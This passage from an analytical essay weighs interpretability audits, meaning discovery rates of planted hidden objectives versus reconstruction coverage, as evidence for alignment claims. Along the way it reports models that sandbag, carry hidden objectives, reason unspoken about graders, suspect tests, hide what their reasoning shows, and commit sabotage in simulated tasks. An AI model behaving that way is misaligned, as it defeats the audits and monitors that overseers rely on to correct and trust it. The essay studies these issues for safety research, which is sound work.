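A confidence interval covers only the luck of the draw. It allows for the chance that another 59 objectives of the same kind would have included a few that the auditors missed, but not for kinds that the researchers would never have planted. Suppose that 59 audits produce no misses, and that 20% of the objectives that could arise in practice are of a kind absent from the audits, which auditors would always miss. The overall miss rate could then be as high as

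0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%

With 299 clean audits, the first part falls to 0.8% and the total to about 21%. Five times as much work has lowered the bound by 3 points, and more audits of the same kind could never bring it below 20%.

The choice of models may well matter this much, because the readability of a single quirk varied so much among the models that Szablewski and colleagues trained. A hundred audits of models trained on conversations to be enthusiastic about submarines would provide little evidence about models trained to have the same quirk in another way.

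The bias could also go the other way. In the sandbagging game, the opposing team chose models that it expected to fool the auditors, so the discovery rate in such a game may be lower than the rate for objectives that arise by accident. Planting more varied objectives in more varied ways, and having people who didn't build the auditing tools choose the objectives, should reduce the share that the audits leave out. But the 20% in the example is invented, and audits of planted objectives can't measure the real share.

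## Which measure better forecasts readiness to support an alignment claim

People planning for more capable models want to know whether interpretability will be able to support an alignment claim when they need one. They can't measure that readiness yet, so they have to infer it from something they can measure. Economists similarly use the number of building permits to forecast how many homes builders will finish next year. The forecast works because most permits turn into homes, builders apply for them months ahead, a city can work out how many permits it needs, and hardly anyone applies just to push the number up.

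To forecast readiness, a measure of interpretability needs a known relation to readiness, a tendency to change before readiness does, a threshold for "enough", and some resistance to gaming. The discovery rate does better on the relation and the threshold. Coverage changes earlier, though much of that change has little to do with readiness. People can game both measures, but the discovery rate is easier to protect.

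### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the auditors wrongly accuse 10% of harmless models. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 have a hidden objective and 900 don't. If the auditors catch 75% of hidden objectives, they clear 25 of the 100 bad models and 810 of the 900 harmless ones. A clean report therefore leaves a chance of 25 in 835, or 3.0%. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

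chance after a clean report = *π*(1 − *d*) / [*π*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)]

Here *π* is the chance before the audit, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, which is 10% throughout the table.

| Chance before the audit | Auditors catch 19% | Auditors catch 75% | Auditors catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90% | 0.28% | 0.011% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 47% | 22% | 1.1% |

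Three successes in four audits are compatible with any detection rate from about 19% to 99%. For a reviewer who starts at 10%, the same clean report could therefore be almost worthless or could cut the risk about eightyfold. The reviewer doesn't have to pick one end of the range, though. Someone who began by treating every detection rate as equally likely would, after three successes in four, expect the auditors to catch two thirds of hidden objectives, and would end up at about 4%. (This assumes that a real objective would be as easy to find as the planted one.)

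By the same formula, a reviewer who starts at 10% and will accept at most 1% needs auditors who catch at least 92% of hidden objectives. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take 36 audits in a row without a miss. To get down to 0.1%, the auditors would have to catch 99.2%, and establishing that would take about 370 audits.

The starting chance that a model has a hidden objective is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody knows how to measure it. But reviewers who disagree about it can still agree on how much an audit should change their estimates. With a 75% detection rate, a clean report multiplies each reviewer's odds of a hidden objective by 0.28.

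### Why FVE doesn't turn into a probability

To apply Bayes' rule to an FVE of 0.8, a reviewer needs to know how much more often harmless models get that score than models with a hidden objective do. There is little reason to expect any difference. If the travel assistant's loyalty to Corvane accounts for a thousandth of the variance, the assistant will score about the same with or without it, so the score should not change the reviewer's odds that the assistant has a hidden objective.

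A supporter of coverage could reply that the evidence is what researchers found when they read the explanations, and that a high FVE makes "we read them and found nothing" more convincing. That is reasonable, but it brings back the detection rate, because the reviewer now needs the chance that readers would have found an objective if there was one. That chance is roughly a product of three others:

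*d* = chance that the explanation captures the objective × chance that it is then recognisable × chance that the auditor then notices and reports it

If these are 90%, 60% and 50%, the auditors catch 27% of objectives. FVE is mainly evidence about the first, and unless it is nearly perfect, the explanation could still miss a faint signal. Researchers will need to run audits at many levels of FVE to know whether 0.8 is enough or 0.95 is too low.

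Multiplying the steps' success rates also means that a discovery rate may give little early warning of progress. If each step works 30% of the time, auditors find 2.7% of objectives. At 60% they find 22%, and at 90% they find 73%. A field could double the reliability of every step and still appear to be failing, then improve very quickly. Coverage starts to rise in the first rounds of training, but early on this is mostly a sign that training is working, and coverage can keep rising after a tool's usefulness to auditors has levelled off or started to fall.

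Auditing games can give earlier warning if researchers run them at several levels of difficulty. Auditors would start with models that sabotage openly, then move on to models that hide it better. Their progress would be visible long before their success rate on the hardest models rose.

A laboratory can game both measures. It can raise its discovery rate by auditing easier models, allowing more guesses or tuning its tools to a public benchmark, and it can raise an NLA's FVE by letting the descriptions quote the text. A fairly good remedy for the first problem is to have outsiders plant new objectives and keep them secret until the audit. Testing on new text doesn't protect FVE in the same way, because an NLA that has learned to quote will quote the new passages too.

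### What developers do with interpretability now

In its pre-release audits, Anthropic uses interpretability mostly to explain behaviour someone has already noticed and to look for thoughts a model doesn't express. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian and four other languages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA on one conversation for each language and found that the model was already representing the language well before it wrote in it. The descriptions suggested that Opus was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker, which led the researchers to the faulty training data. In another case, a calculator returned a wrong answer to a problem, and Opus gave the right one without mentioning the error. It had apparently worked out the answer while reading the problem. During the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview,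 an NLA revealed unspoken reasoning about how a grader would score the model's work.

The researchers hedge these findings and check them by other methods. In one check, they edited a description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When Opus was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, and the model's couplets then tended to end in "mouse" or "house", though this worked only about half the time. They can't directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and the suspicion measured by the NLA went down as expected.

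Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. In these cards, Anthropic used interpretability on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model had unexpressed negative emotions, and usually included warnings about how far to trust the results.

This kind of use requires much less of a tool than an alignment claim does. A tool that leads to the cause of a strange behaviour one time in seven is useful, because researchers can confirm the good leads and drop the rest. Without the training data, agents with an NLA found hidden objectives about 15% of the time at best. If auditors with that success rate reported no hidden objective, a reviewer's estimate of the chance that the model has one would fall only from 10% to 9.5%, again assuming a 10% false alarm rate.

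Evidence from model internals is more urgently needed for the newest models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research. But Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Including interpretability among the four kinds of evidence doesn't show that the low rating would be less convincing without it.

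Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these system cards at length, tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk from misalignment is low. But he complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each category of risk and then decides by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a threshold. On biological risks, for example, he asks what higher score would have changed the decision. An alignment assessment has the same problem if nobody states beforehand how good the audits have to be.

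In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models from inside the company, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Interpretability researchers from one of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The work is meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. The detectability claim is closest to this dispute, and Apollo would need something like a detection rate to support it, because a score for how well someone can reconstruct the activations wouldn't be enough.

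### Replacing visible reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. It is the main alternative to interpretability as evidence about what a model is doing. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that until interpretability can provide similar insight, developers should prefer designs that have to write out long reasoning, other things being equal. It judged that interpretability might one day match or exceed visible reasoning but did not yet do so.

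The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view in May. According to its summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report based on 25 expert interviews found that newer methods were not mature enough to make up for the oversight that could be lost. *Loss of Oversight*, the report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), describes tools that look inside models as a promising backstop. Companies were starting to use simple probes in their products, but they used more advanced tools only experimentally, in audits.

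In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It also said that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Developers may therefore lose this source of evidence before interpretability can replace it.

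The Forum's standard of "similar levels of insight" is about outcomes, so no reconstruction score would show whether interpretability meets it. Researchers could find out by giving one group of auditors a model's written reasoning and another group its activations, then comparing what the two groups find.

### Forecasts made in public

The best-known forecast is Amodei's goal, from April 2025, that interpretability would reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This is an outcome measure, although he didn't define "reliably" or "most". With less than a month of 2026 left, the published results are well short of it. The best agent in *AuditBench* succeeded in 58% of audits, and its main tool didn't look inside the model. The goal could still be met if "by 2027" means by the end of that year. Amodei also said he would bet strongly that interpretability could reliably diagnose even very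 advanced AI within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035.

In the same essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those numbers, the researchers had found at most about 3%. He doesn't give a percentage that would be enough, and it is hard to see how he could have, because the features not yet found might include all of the dangerous ones or none.

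The reply *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* disputes its author's earlier view that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful systems. This is also a forecast about outcomes, and nothing has contradicted it so far. Both forecasts could be right. Most problems in a model may be ordinary ones, like mismatched languages in the training data, and a tool could find nearly all of those and still miss a model that was deceiving its developers. An alignment claim depends mainly on problems like deception, so meeting Amodei's goal might not be enough to support one.

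The AI Security Institute's forecast has done better. In May 2026 it predicted that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened, and it then tracked the properties behind that prediction in its tests of new models. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The forecast did not concern coverage or planted objectives, but it could be checked within seven months because the institute measured the same properties on each new model.

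### Using the measures together

Researchers could use coverage while developing tools, because it takes little compute and they can measure it after every round of training. They could then use discovery rates to decide which tools are good enough to rely on, and add a third measure, prediction, to test the tools on ordinary models. Barez and colleagues also want several kinds of evidence and propose judging claims about a model's mechanisms on five dimensions together.

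Coverage helps catch outright failures during development, such as an NLA whose descriptions don't allow any reconstruction. The objection is that it ranks working tools badly. It would therefore be safer to drop tools with very poor scores and choose among the rest with quick tests of tasks an auditor needs to do, such as recovering a secret word.

Certifying a tool by its discovery rate covers only a particular combination of tool, auditor and model. Changing the auditing agent or the model's training could change the rate considerably. According to a Japanese-language summary on the news site HeadTopics, OpenAI similarly argues in a post that evidence that justified trusting one generation of models may not be enough for the next, more capable one. Developers would therefore have to repeat the certification often, with new planted objectives each time, and would still have to assume that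 planted objectives resemble real ones.

Prediction under changed inputs avoids that assumption. Karvonen and colleagues test whether a tool helps someone predict the effect of an edited prompt, following a 2023 proposal by Chen and colleagues. Researchers can run this test on the same model a company wants to release. One full investigation, with its set of edited prompts, costs $1 to $2 with Claude Opus and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. The right answers come from running the edited prompts, so they stay right even with a weaker investigator.

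One objection is that anyone who can query the model can run the edited prompt, so nobody needs the prediction. Google DeepMind already investigates misbehaviour by experiment. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated tasks that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. They traced many of these cases to overeagerness, and the rate tended to fall close to zero when they made the tasks more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. Karvonen and colleagues accept the objection, but argue that doing well on their test is some reason to trust a tool in cases that no one can check. They also acknowledge that no one knows how high a perfect predictor could score, since some effects may be impossible to foresee without running the experiment.

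Absolute prediction scores could also become excellent without any progress in interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially and came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the text. They also got better at judging whether a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, had changed their answer, a task they hadn't trained on. But when the researchers trained a small Qwen model and a small Llama model on data about each other, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The models had apparently learned from examples how such models behave, without using any special access to their own internals.

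Results with planted hints may not carry over to more general questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which a training method gained 35 percentage points on a hint test but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

NLAs would currently get a mixed result under the combined scheme, because they have helped auditors find a planted objective but have not helped anyone predict ordinary behaviour. A developer could treat the second result as a reason to discount the first when the objective in question was not planted. How much to discount it is a matter of judgement, since no one has yet compared the two scores across enough tools to see whether they rise together.
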